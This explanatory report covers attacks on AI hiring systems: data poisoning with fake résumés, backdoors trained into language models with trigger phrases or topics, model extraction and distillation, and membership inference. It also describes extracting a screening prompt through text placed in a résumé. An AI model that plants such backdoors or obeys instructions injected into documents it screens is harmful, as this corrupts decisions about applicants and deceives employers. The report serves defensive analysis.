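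## How can poisoned data corrupt a hiring model?

Data poisoning changes what a model learns, so it can affect applicants who have no connection to the attacker. It works best on rare kinds of applicant or employer, because the model has few genuine records of them. The most direct evidence is *Fake Resume Attacks* (Yamashita, Tran and Lee, 2024), an experiment with models that predict a person's next employer. Most other results come from fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, and may not carry over to hiring.

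### How outside records get into the training data

Attackers can poison a hiring model most easily through public profiles and job advertisements. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) describes a hiring model whose developers drew training data from Hacker News, a technology forum. They collected about 76,000 job posts and 20,300 posts from people looking for work, and anyone can write such a post. The developers also used a million profiles that a live hiring platform had gathered from public sources. They used these as a pool of candidates to recommend, but a model trained on such profiles instead would learn from whatever people had written about themselves.

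Job platforms collect profiles directly from their users. Yamashita and colleagues point out that users can easily open several accounts, and that platforms seldom verify work histories because it costs too much. They cite the discovery in 2022 of 1,000 LinkedIn profiles for nonexistent Chinese SpaceX engineers.

Past hiring decisions are harder for an outsider to tamper with because recruiters supply these labels, but an insider can do more. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who can't invent records but can choose which genuine ones go into the training set, or influence some of the decisions that become labels. The paper's example is lending, but a recruiter could do the same with hiring data.

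Some systems may also learn from feedback, such as which profiles recruiters open or save, so anyone with a recruiter's account could add to the training data. Outside hiring, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), includes Tay among its real incidents.

An attacker's last route is through a base model that a developer downloads and adapts. In what Cinà and colleagues call fine-tuning, the developer trains only the final part of the model on their own data. The part that turns text into numbers doesn't change, so anything an attacker planted in it remains. A developer who pays another company to do all the training takes a similar risk.

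Applicants may even poison a model by accident. They might list skills in hidden text only to get a better score on one application, but if a developer trains on their résumés without removing that text, the model learns from those skills too.

One defence is to check where each record came from. Suppose that 10 of an employer's 10,000 training records falsely say "hired". A random check of 100 records would have only about a 10% chance of catching any of them, but comparing every "hired" label with the payroll should catch them all. A platform that trains on public profiles can't do this because it has no payroll to consult. The payroll check also misses cases where a recruiter really did hire ten friends or left out genuine records.

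### Why rare traits are the easiest to poison

Suppose 20 past applicants had a rare certificate and the employer hired 6 of them. Someone then adds 10 false records of certificate holders who were hired. The table compares the effect of these records with that of 10 false records for a common trait.

| Trait | Genuine records | With ten false hires |
|---|---|---|
| Rare certificate | 6 of 20 hired (30%) | 16 of 30 hired (53%) |
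| Common trait | 600 of 2,000 hired (30%) | 610 of 2,010 hired (30.3%) |

Raising the hiring rate for the common trait to 53% would take 1,000 false records. A real model weighs many features, so its scores won't follow these percentages exactly, but they are also easier to distort for a trait that rarely appears in its training data.

Developers can make a model's estimates for rare traits less sensitive to a few records by pulling them towards the overall average. If the calculation includes 20 additional hypothetical certificate holders, with the usual 30% hired, the false records raise the estimate to 44% instead of 53%. This adjustment also disadvantages honest applicants whose certificate really does matter. If the employer had hired 16 of the 20 genuine holders, the same adjustment would lower the estimate from 80% to 55%.

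Researchers usually describe poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

max over Dₚ of W(D′, θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ Dₚ, θ)

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training:

- D is the set of genuine training records, Dₚ is the set of poisoned ones, and ∪ joins them.
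- θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to the certificate.
- L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the records.
- θ\* is the set of parameters with the smallest loss, and so the model that the developer ends up with.

In the outer problem, the attacker chooses Dₚ to make W as large as possible. W measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's purpose on D′, a set of unpoisoned records. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole model would use a broad sample for D′ and the model's error for W. To help ten friends with the certificate, the attacker would put only those friends in D′ and use their average score for W.

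The attacker can't know what a poisoned record will do without retraining the model, so finding effective poison takes a lot of computation. A typical attack program changes one poisoned record slightly in a direction that should increase W, retrains the model, and moves on to the next record, stopping when W no longer improves. A black-box attacker, who doesn't have the real training data, can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and hope that poison developed against the substitute also works on the real model.

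### Fake résumés on a job platform

Yamashita and colleagues used this black-box approach against career-prediction models, which predict a person's next employer from their past ones. A job platform can use these predictions to recommend companies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters, so a poisoned model affects both.

The platform company FutureFit AI supplied anonymised career histories of Americans who had held at least five jobs. One dataset had 10,017 résumés from technology and the other had 10,373 from business. Each dataset mentioned about 12,000 companies.

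The researchers' program, FRANCIS, builds a fake career one job at a time, choosing each employer based on the earlier ones and a random input. To keep careers believable, it uses a network that links two companies if a real person has moved from one to the other. In the main tests, companies in a fake career could be at most three links apart. The program uses a substitute career-prediction model to learn which careers make that model predict the target company more often, or less often if the aim is to demote it.

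The researchers then added the fake résumés to the training data of NEMO (developed by LinkedIn), AHEAD and NAOMI, three models that FRANCIS had no access to. The attack worked on all three. The table gives the results for NEMO. Each figure is the number of times the target companies appeared in people's top ten predictions after the attack, divided by the number before it, so 2 means twice as often and anything below 1 means less often. The first figure in each cell is for technology and the second is for business.

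| Attack | 0.1% fake résumés | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote small companies | 1.32 / 1.23 | 4.98 / 3.56 | 15.46 / 9.57 | 23.17 / 10.48 |
| Promote large companies | 1.26 / 1.10 | 1.67 / 1.39 | 3.80 / 2.81 | 3.36 / 2.88 |
| Promote companies of any size | 1.13 / 1.16 | 2.49 / 2.27 | 6.36 / 7.90 | 9.45 / 8.27 |
| Demote small companies | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
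| Demote large companies | 1.02 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Demote companies of any size | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.68 |
| Match a random fifth of users with large companies | 1.12 / 1.17 | 2.24 / 1.54 | 6.64 / 2.32 | 13.08 / 2.70 |
| Match users who never worked for a large company with large companies | 1.11 / 0.98 | 1.51 / 1.56 | 2.90 / 2.45 | 3.80 / 2.48 |

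Small companies had fewer than 200 employees and large ones more than 10,000. Each company attack had 100 randomly chosen targets. As in the certificate example, targets with few genuine records were easier to promote.

The largest ratios represent small absolute increases. Yamashita and colleagues publish no absolute figures, but these can be estimated because each person's list has only ten places. If the technology model could predict any of the 11,679 companies in its data, the average company appeared in about 0.09% of lists, or nine in 10,000. Multiplying that by 23 gives about 2%, while a 32% increase would add about three more lists in 10,000.

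The effects of the smallest attacks are also hard to separate from chance. For comparison, the researchers made careers by picking jobs at random and inserting a target company. At 0.1%, these careers were meant to promote small technology companies, but the companies' ratio was 0.83. When GPT-4 was asked to write careers that would help the same companies, the ratio was 0.73. If attempts at promotion can reduce a company's visibility by about a quarter, a gain of similar size from FRANCIS may be partly luck. The researchers don't report how much the ratios vary between training runs. The gains at 1% and above are much too large to dismiss as luck.

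The last two rows cover large groups of users and seem to count how often large companies appeared in those users' predictions, not whether the users reached a shortlist with a fixed number of places. They therefore don't show that one applicant can move up one recruiter's list. An attempt to make users less visible to large companies had little effect.

Ten fake accounts make up 0.1% of a dataset this size, but on a platform with 100 million profiles, 0.1% would be 100,000. The attack might need far fewer, however, if its effect depends more on the number of fake résumés than on their share. When the researchers combined the two datasets, which halved the share made up by ten fake résumés, the target companies' visibility still rose by 30%, compared with 32% and 23% in the separate datasets. With two fake résumés among 20,000, it rose by 14%, though that could easily be chance.

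*IndirectAD* (2025) reports gains from similarly small amounts of poison in general recommendation systems, with fake profiles making up as little as 0.05% of the data. These profiles link the item the attacker wants to promote to a second item that serves as a bridge to the target users. The tests used public benchmark datasets, none of them from hiring. Neither study tested whether the attack could get past a working platform's defences against fake accounts.

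Mu and colleagues were inspired by the fake careers for the invented jobs described earlier, but those careers were meant to change a single decision and did not change the model itself.

### Would retraining reveal the attack?

In a defence called RONI (reject on negative impact), a developer trains the model with and without a new batch of records and rejects the batch if it lowers accuracy. This requires a trusted set of records for measuring accuracy, and it catches only poison that lowers the model's overall accuracy.

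A developer checking the model's accuracy would probably miss the FRANCIS attack. When Yamashita and colleagues trained their substitute model for 20 more rounds with 1% fake résumés, its accuracy improved by 0.88% to 1.28%, depending on the dataset and the target. The same training without fake résumés improved it by 1.01% to 1.19%. The cruder attacks changed accuracy only slightly more, so a developer would have trouble noticing them too.

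Comparing results for particular groups and companies would work better. A company that suddenly appears in five times as many recommendations should stand out, and so should a certificate whose holders' scores jump after one update. Some of these will be false alarms, because the company may really have started hiring or the certificate may have become valuable. An attacker can also spread the change over several updates so that no single update looks suspicious.

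### Removing the records that fit worst

Many older defences look for outliers, records that differ sharply from the rest. Attackers can evade these defences by making poisoned records that resemble genuine ones. One fast attack by Jagielski and colleagues generates records with the same averages and correlations as the training data, then pushes their values to the extremes of the normal range. In hiring, a false record copied from a real certificate holder, with only the outcome changed, would contain nothing unusual.

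Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They used data on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Poisoning multiplied the average squared error by up to 155.7. In the warfarin test, it changed the recommended dose for three-quarters of patients by an average of 93%.

Their defence, TRIM, uses trimmed regression. Given N training records, of which n are genuine, it works as follows:

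1. Pick n of the N records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction is from the recorded outcome for every record.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

In most of the tests, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the error of a model trained on unpoisoned data. RONI's error was up to 71 times as high as TRIM's.

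TRIM requires an estimate of how many records are poisoned, which an employer wouldn't know. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned records inevitably stay in the training data. If it is too high, TRIM also discards genuine records that fit the model poorly, which in hiring would include those of people with unusual careers.

TRIM could also fail completely on the certificate example. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine records, the employer hired 30% of all applicants, and the model considers only the certificate. With ten false records added, it predicts a 53% chance of being hired for certificate holders and 30% for everyone else. If 1 stands for hired, the prediction is off by 0.47 for a false hire and by 0.70 for a genuine hire without the certificate. TRIM would then discard ten genuine hires and keep all ten false records. Hiring outcomes are much noisier than warfarin doses, so a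 false one doesn't stand out as clearly.

### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical limit on the damage that a given amount of poison can do, whatever the attacker tries. Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for the problem that TRIM tries to solve. If α is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of genuine ones, then for ordinary regression the average squared error on at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records is at most

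(1 + α / (1 − α)) × (the error of a model trained without poison)

When α is 20%, the multiplier is 1.25. The proof applies to the best possible solution, which TRIM doesn't always find.

In the hiring example, α is 0.1% and the multiplier is almost exactly 1, but the guarantee covers only 9,990 of the 10,000 genuine records. The other ten could all be certificate holders, which would be half of that group. Even within the 9,990, the average error can be low while the error for a small group is high.

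Another approach is to split the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, train a model on each, and decide by majority vote. Each false record goes into one part, so it can change at most one vote. If an applicant is accepted by 61 votes to 39, ten false records can at most narrow the result to 51 to 49. This approach can also disadvantage people with rare traits. If the data includes only 20 genuine certificate holders, at least 80 of the models would be trained without one, so the vote would give the certificate little weight even if it predicted success.

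### Making a model discriminate

An attacker may want to harm a group of people rather than promote anyone. Chang and colleagues studied models designed to treat two groups equally, and found that an attack can make them less fair than ordinary models. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and Adult, census data for predicting income. Neither dataset comes from hiring. The figures below are for COMPAS.

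The fairness standard was equalized odds, which requires a model to make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Chang and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of it with a fairness gap:

Δ = max over y of | Pr(f(X) ≠ y given S = 0, Y = y) − Pr(f(X) ≠ y given S = 1, Y = y) |

Here X is a person's features, f(X) is the model's prediction, Y is the correct answer and S is the person's group. The formula gives the larger of two differences between the groups, one in the share of qualified people the model rejects and the other in the share of unqualified people it accepts. If the model rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, the result is at least 0.20.

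The attacker could add one record for every ten genuine ones. In the weaker attack, the attacker could only choose which real, correctly labeled records to add. In the stronger attack, the attacker could also reverse their labels. The table gives the fairness gap on new, unpoisoned data under the most damaging version of each attack.

| Model | No attack | Chosen real records | Reversed labels allowed |
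|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.1 in training | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gap of at most 0.01 in training | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| No gap allowed in training | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The model with the strictest fairness requirement was the least fair. The attack placed most of its records in the smallest subgroup, which in this dataset was Black defendants with the less common label. A few records that don't fit have little effect on a model without a fairness requirement. A model that has to equalise error rates gives that small subgroup much more weight, so the added records distort it. It also loses accuracy on the majority in order to keep the error rates equal. With one added record for every five genuine ones, the fair models were barely more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer.

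Reversing labels added almost nothing to the damage, so checking every label would give little protection. The employer would also have to check how the records were chosen. A simple safeguard is to use every application from a fixed period, so that nobody can choose which ones to include.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew the training data and method, and supplied a tenth as many records as the employer already had, which an outsider would struggle to do. The researchers also removed hard-to-predict cases from the clean data but let the attacker use them. The results aren't a good reason to abandon fairness requirements, because unequal treatment affects applicants every day and this attack is so far hypothetical in hiring. When there was no attack, the requirements cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.06 or 0.07.

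Some groups are easier to target than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) used artificial datasets and the Adult dataset to measure how many poisoned records it takes to make a simple linear model misclassify at least half of a chosen group. Almost every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied much more between groups when the model could separate the classes cleanly.

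Rose and colleagues compared how well an ordinary model and one that misclassifies a particular group fit clean data. This difference in fit was the best predictor of the group's vulnerability. If the second model fits nearly as well, a small amount of poisoned data is enough to make the ordinary model misclassify the group. Vulnerability was hard to predict from descriptions such as age or occupation, so an employer can't rely on them alone to identify the groups that need protection.

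Hiring data probably resembles the overlapping case, since even experienced people often disagree about who is a good match. If so, most groups would be fairly easy to target. Nobody seems to have tested this on hiring records.

### Poisoned data and biased employers

A model can learn to discriminate without any attack. If an employer's recruiters used to reject qualified women, a model trained on their decisions learns to do the same. This is learned bias rather than poisoning, because nobody altered the records to control the model.

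The bias can then reinforce itself. Suppose the model ranks certificate holders low because recruiters used to reject them. Recruiters who read only the top of the list hire even fewer of them, and those decisions become the next round of training data. The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Chang and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a model that predicts who will repay can learn only from people who got a loan. They cite research showing that such a model can remain unfair to the wider population even after it is corrected for fairness.

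A developer can remove ten poisoned records by deleting them, but this doesn't help when the genuine data reflects an employer's biased decisions. TRIM and similar methods rely on most records being sound, so if most past decisions were unfair, they might discard the fair ones for not fitting the pattern. The employer needs new evidence, which it could get by having trained assessors judge a random sample of rejected applicants without knowing the original decision.

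It may be impossible to tell deliberate poisoning from ordinary bias using the data alone. Ten undeserved hires look the same whether a manager was helping friends or trying to corrupt the model, and Chang and colleagues warn that a deliberate attack could pass for historical discrimination. Whether or not the law requires training data to be documented, a log of who added or changed each record, and when, would help an investigator more than another statistical test.

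### Backdoors in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on far more text. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then the trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included only 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

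The certificate example suggests why the share of poisoned data matters so little. When a trigger appears only in the poisoned data, even billions of words of clean text contain nothing to counteract what the model learns about it.

A recruiter would notice gibberish, but Souly and colleagues also tested a behavior closer to a hiring decision. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on résumés and verdicts could face a similar attack, but the attacker would need to control both the résumés and the verdicts.

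The trigger can also be a topic instead of a particular phrase. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) examine attackers who build a biased model and share it for others to download. In one method, the attacker instructs a capable model to answer questions about a chosen topic negatively, then trains a new model on the questions and answers without that instruction. The new model learns to be negative about the topic without being told to. If the attacker chose a university as the topic, any graduate who listed their degree could trigger the bias.

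In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that both phrases and subjects worked as triggers. Subjects were generally better than phrases at producing negative bias, and neither was good at producing positive bias. If that holds for hiring, a backdoor would be better at hurting a competitor's former employees than at helping the attacker's friends.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025) includes the test most similar to judging applicants. It uses language-model agents to create backdoors with natural-sounding triggers, and one of its tests manipulates a model's reviews of research papers. Reviewing a paper, like screening a résumé, involves reading a document and evaluating it. None of these studies tested a backdoor on a hiring system, and there seems to be no published experiment that did.

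An ordinary accuracy test won't find a backdoor, because the test résumés don't contain the trigger. Deleting hidden text won't remove a trigger that is an ordinary, visible phrase. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Das and colleagues tested two methods designed to remove backdoors. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal calculations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with a trusted model's and replaces any word that the suspect model favours far more strongly. Both reduced the backdoors' effect, but removal either made the model noticeably less capable or required a lot of computing. CleanGen also fails if the same attacker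 has poisoned both models.

An employer could more simply run the same résumés through models from two suppliers and investigate large differences. This would produce many false alarms, since unpoisoned models often disagree about candidates.

### Has anyone poisoned a working hiring system?

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of data poisoning in a deployed hiring system. Cinà and colleagues list real incidents, but these involve chatbots, search suggestions and image search. In one, extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to make Google's image search return an antisemitic result. The fake SpaceX engineers are the nearest example from recruitment, but Yamashita and colleagues cite them to show how easily fake profiles get onto a platform and don't claim that the profiles changed any model.

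The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that hiring systems are safe. A poisoned record may look like any other application, unlike a hidden command, which leaves a sentence in a file that a recruiter can find. Vendors that discover an attack have little reason to publish it. To confirm a suspected attack, a vendor would have to retrain the model without the suspect records and compare the results, which it can do only if it has kept the old training data.

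## Can a hiring model, or the applicant data behind it, be stolen?

An attacker who can send enough queries can copy a simple scoring model exactly and a complex one approximately. Researchers have demonstrated this with census data, credit records and general-purpose language models, but not with a commercial hiring system. Applicants' personal data has been easier to reach. In 2025 two researchers got into the system behind a recruitment chatbot for McDonald's restaurants by typing 123456 as both username and password.

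### Recovering a model from its scores

Suppose a hiring system uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This one considers only whether the applicant has a degree (x₁) and a certificate (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the intercept β are secret. To find them, the attacker submits three résumés and calculates ln(score / (1 − score)) for each. This value equals β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

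| Résumé submitted | Score | ln(score / (1 − score)) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0,0) | 0.269 | −1 | β = −1 |
| Degree only (1,0) | 0.5 | 0 | w₁ = 1 |
| Certificate only (0,1) | 0.731 | 1 | w₂ = 2 |

The attacker now knows that the certificate counts twice as much as the degree, and can calculate, without submitting a fourth résumé, that an applicant with both would score 0.881.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) show in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a logistic model with d features can be copied from d + 1 scores, as long as each query adds new information. That is enough to solve for the model's d weights and its intercept. They needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy logistic models trained on public datasets. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million applications is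 no harder to copy than one trained on a thousand.

The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial prediction services. On Amazon's service, copying a model that predicts income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. On BigML, copying a credit-risk decision tree exactly took 1,150 queries. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took about 11,000 queries to copy almost perfectly.

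### When the answer is only "accept" or "reject"

A system that hides its scores reveals much less. If the example model accepts anyone who scores at least 0.6, it accepts certificate holders with or without a degree and rejects everyone else. A model that ignored degrees could make the same four decisions, so the attacker can predict every decision but can't work out the weights.

An attacker can learn more from numerical features. If the model also uses years of experience, the attacker can submit the same résumé with eight years and with four, then keep halving the gap until they find the point where rejection turns into acceptance. Each such point gives the attacker an equation for the model's weights.

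In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as when the model returned scores. Another method, which retrained a copy on the cases the copy was least sure about, needed 827 queries to match more than 99% of the original's decisions. Copying neural networks took about 108,000 queries for a match of roughly 99%.

A hiring system adds an obstacle because the attacker submits a document, which the software then turns into features. Tramèr and colleagues found that a simple conversion step made little difference to their retraining method on linear models. They didn't test text features but expected that an attacker could reverse-engineer them. If a hiring model applied logistic regression to a public 512-number embedding, an attacker who knew which embedding it used would need 513 scores to recover the model.

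### Who can send enough queries?

An ordinary applicant usually gets one answer, weeks later, and can't resubmit the same résumé with a single word changed. Someone with an employer's account can upload résumés all day, as can someone with a trial version unless the vendor limits it. Public résumé-checking services also return instant scores, but copying one helps an attacker only if employers use the same or a similar model.

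A competitor may be able to copy a hiring model from a paying customer's ordinary records. An employer that scores 10,000 real applicants a year collects 10,000 pairs of résumés and scores. If it gave those records to a competing vendor, the competitor could train a copy of the model on them, and nothing in the original vendor's logs would look suspicious. Language-model developers already face this problem. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people had with the models through legitimate accounts.

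### What an attacker can do with a copy

An applicant with a copy of the model can try thousands of wordings at home and submit only the version that scores best, which gets round the limit of one answer per application. In the black-box attack described earlier, Samadi and colleagues similarly trained a network to predict helpful words. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which researchers trained a substitute on a model's outputs and used it to prepare inputs that also fooled the original.

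The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that attackers can study a copy of a model offline or use it to recover private data, without the usage limits on the original. A rival vendor might instead sell the copy.

A rival who copies the model wants the copy to judge applicants well, even if it sometimes disagrees with the original, whereas an applicant wants it to make the same mistakes as the original, which they hope to exploit.

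Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found that two copies of a language model can be about equally accurate but differ in how closely their wording matches the original's. They used six methods to train a small model on 1,000 answers from a much larger one, then measured the small model's accuracy on standard tests and the similarity of its wording to the larger model's. Two of the methods reached almost the same accuracy, about 61%, but the first scored 0.337 for similarity and the second 0.073, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The second method trained the small model only on the final answers, so the model learned to solve the tasks without learning to respond in the same way.

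### How a screening prompt can leak

Many hiring systems may contain little worth copying beyond their instructions. If a vendor uses a commercial language model, the vendor's own work may be mostly the screening prompt, the text that tells the model how to judge applicants. That prompt may list requirements, cut-offs and the exact labels for each verdict.

An applicant can use a résumé to ask the model to repeat its instructions, the same route Barach describes for prompt injection. But the model's output normally goes to the recruiter, so the applicant learns something only if the system sends them text the model wrote, such as automated feedback or a chatbot's reply. Someone with a recruiter's account can ask the model for its instructions directly.

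A leaked prompt would make other attacks easier, for example by revealing the exact verdict label that Mu and colleagues put in their most successful hidden text. None of the screening experiments discussed so far measured how often prompts leak.

Restricting a model's output is a good defence, since a model that can return only a number or a preset reply can't easily reveal its instructions. The researchers who examined the McDonald's chatbot tried prompt injection on it as applicants, but this failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from a fixed list of responses.

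### Copying language models on a large scale

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a routine way to make a smaller, cheaper model. It becomes a form of extraction when the owner of the original hasn't agreed. *DistillGuard* (2026) argues that unauthorized distillation is a more practical threat than recovering a language model's internal weights, because the attacker needs only standard training tools and no knowledge of the model's design. Researchers have recovered only some of the weights of commercial language models.

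Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly targeted grading against a rubric, among other abilities. A screening model does something similar when it checks a résumé against a list of requirements, though Anthropic doesn't mention hiring.

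The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China rejects such claims. Moonshot has also denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The American developers have a commercial interest in these accusations, but their accounts are detailed and the agencies support them.

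Some of these attackers wanted the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which providers often hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a hiring system used such a model, the hidden reasoning could include comments about named applicants, so a leak could expose personal data as well as the model's methods.

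Hiring vendors are much smaller targets than OpenAI or Anthropic. But in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, John Hultquist, a security chief at Google, warns that small companies face the same risk, particularly if they trained their models on sensitive business data.

### Can a model reveal who applied?

Models often fit the records they were trained on slightly better than new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a person's record was in the training data. A leading method, LiRA, trains some reference models with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target model behaves more like.

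Recent results suggest that membership inference is weak against large language models trained in the usual way. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports a maximum AUC below 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The attack could do better when a model trained on the same data more than once. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand résumés may well make several passes over them, so the 0.7 limit may not apply to hiring models.

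*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that earlier tests overstated LiRA's success. The attack's precision fell substantially when the developer had used ordinary methods to stop the model fitting its training data too closely and when only a small share of the tested records were in that data. The records it flagged with the most confidence also varied between runs.

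Suppose a company wants to know which of its 500 employees have applied to a competitor, and only 5 have. An attack that detects 20% of the applicants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag one applicant and about five people who never applied. Most of the flags would be wrong because so few employees applied. The company would also need access to the competitor's model and a résumé close to the one each person sent.

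Even a correct result reveals only that the person's record was in the training data. This matters mainly when the model was trained on a single employer's applicants, because the result then implies that the person applied there. Such a result could harm an employee even if it were wrong.

Recovering the contents of a record would be worse. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from a type of model that stores some of its training examples. In another test, they copied a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people the model was trained to recognise. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. A hiring model that compares applicants with stored examples of successful employees could have the same weakness, although nobody in these studies tested one.

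Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, especially those that appear many times. A résumé that appears only once among millions is unlikely to be repeated word for word, but people often send the same résumé to dozens of employers, so a platform that trains on every application may train on dozens of copies. Removing duplicates before training would reduce the risk.

### The McHire flaw

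Most attackers who want applicants' details would do better to look for a badly protected database. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees used McHire, a recruitment site with a chatbot called Olivia made by the company Paradox.ai. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they got into it in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

Two researchers found a login link for Paradox.ai staff, guessed the password and became administrators of a test restaurant. They then applied for one of its jobs and noticed that the site fetched their application by its number, which was close to 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they received another applicant's name and contact details. The site checked that they were logged in but not whether they were allowed to read that record. The response also included a token for logging in as that applicant.

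The researchers conclude that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai describes a much smaller exposure in its statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company says the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It also says that most chat records on the system weren't linked to a candidate and held no personal information.

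Both accounts can be partly right because they count different things. The researchers could reach about 64 million numbered records but looked at only a few, so they couldn't know how many contained personal data or how many belonged to the same person. Only seven downloads have been confirmed. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's also described the effect as limited because the researchers had viewed only five records. Breach law determines whether applicants are entitled to a warning when someone could have read their data.

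Paradox.ai says that nobody else viewed the data, citing records that show no other outsider using the test account, which had been idle since 2019. But according to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the same flaw. To rule out other thefts, the company would have to check whether any account had requested another restaurant's records, and its statement doesn't mention such a check.

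The company disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' report and confirmed the full repair the next evening. Krebs on Security (2025) then separately found that malware on a Paradox.ai developer's personal device had stolen hundreds of passwords. One was a seven-digit password he had used for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the passwords still worked. Krebs on Security doesn't report that anyone used them to take applicants' data.

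Membership inference is slower than exploiting the McHire flaw and reveals much less. The attacker needs technical skill and a copy of the person's résumé, and learns only whether that person's data was probably used to train the model. On McHire, changing a number in a request returned an applicant's name, address and phone number.

### Query limits and coarser answers

Query limits work only if the attacker can't open more accounts. The table shows three campaigns as the targeted companies described them. The descriptions of the last two come from Tom's Hardware's report on the OpenAI campaign.

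| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies against Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot against Anthropic, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 55 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

A limit of 1,000 requests per account would not have stopped the average account in each campaign. Banning accounts doesn't end the problem either, because the networks replace them. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A hiring vendor is in a better position because it has far fewer customers and can check that each one is a real employer before opening even a trial account.

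Software can also look for unusual patterns of queries. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors detected an attack that generated its own questions and follow-ups, but could not reliably distinguish an attack's ordinary-looking queries from normal use. An attacker who submits real résumés to a hiring system would probably be just as hard to detect.

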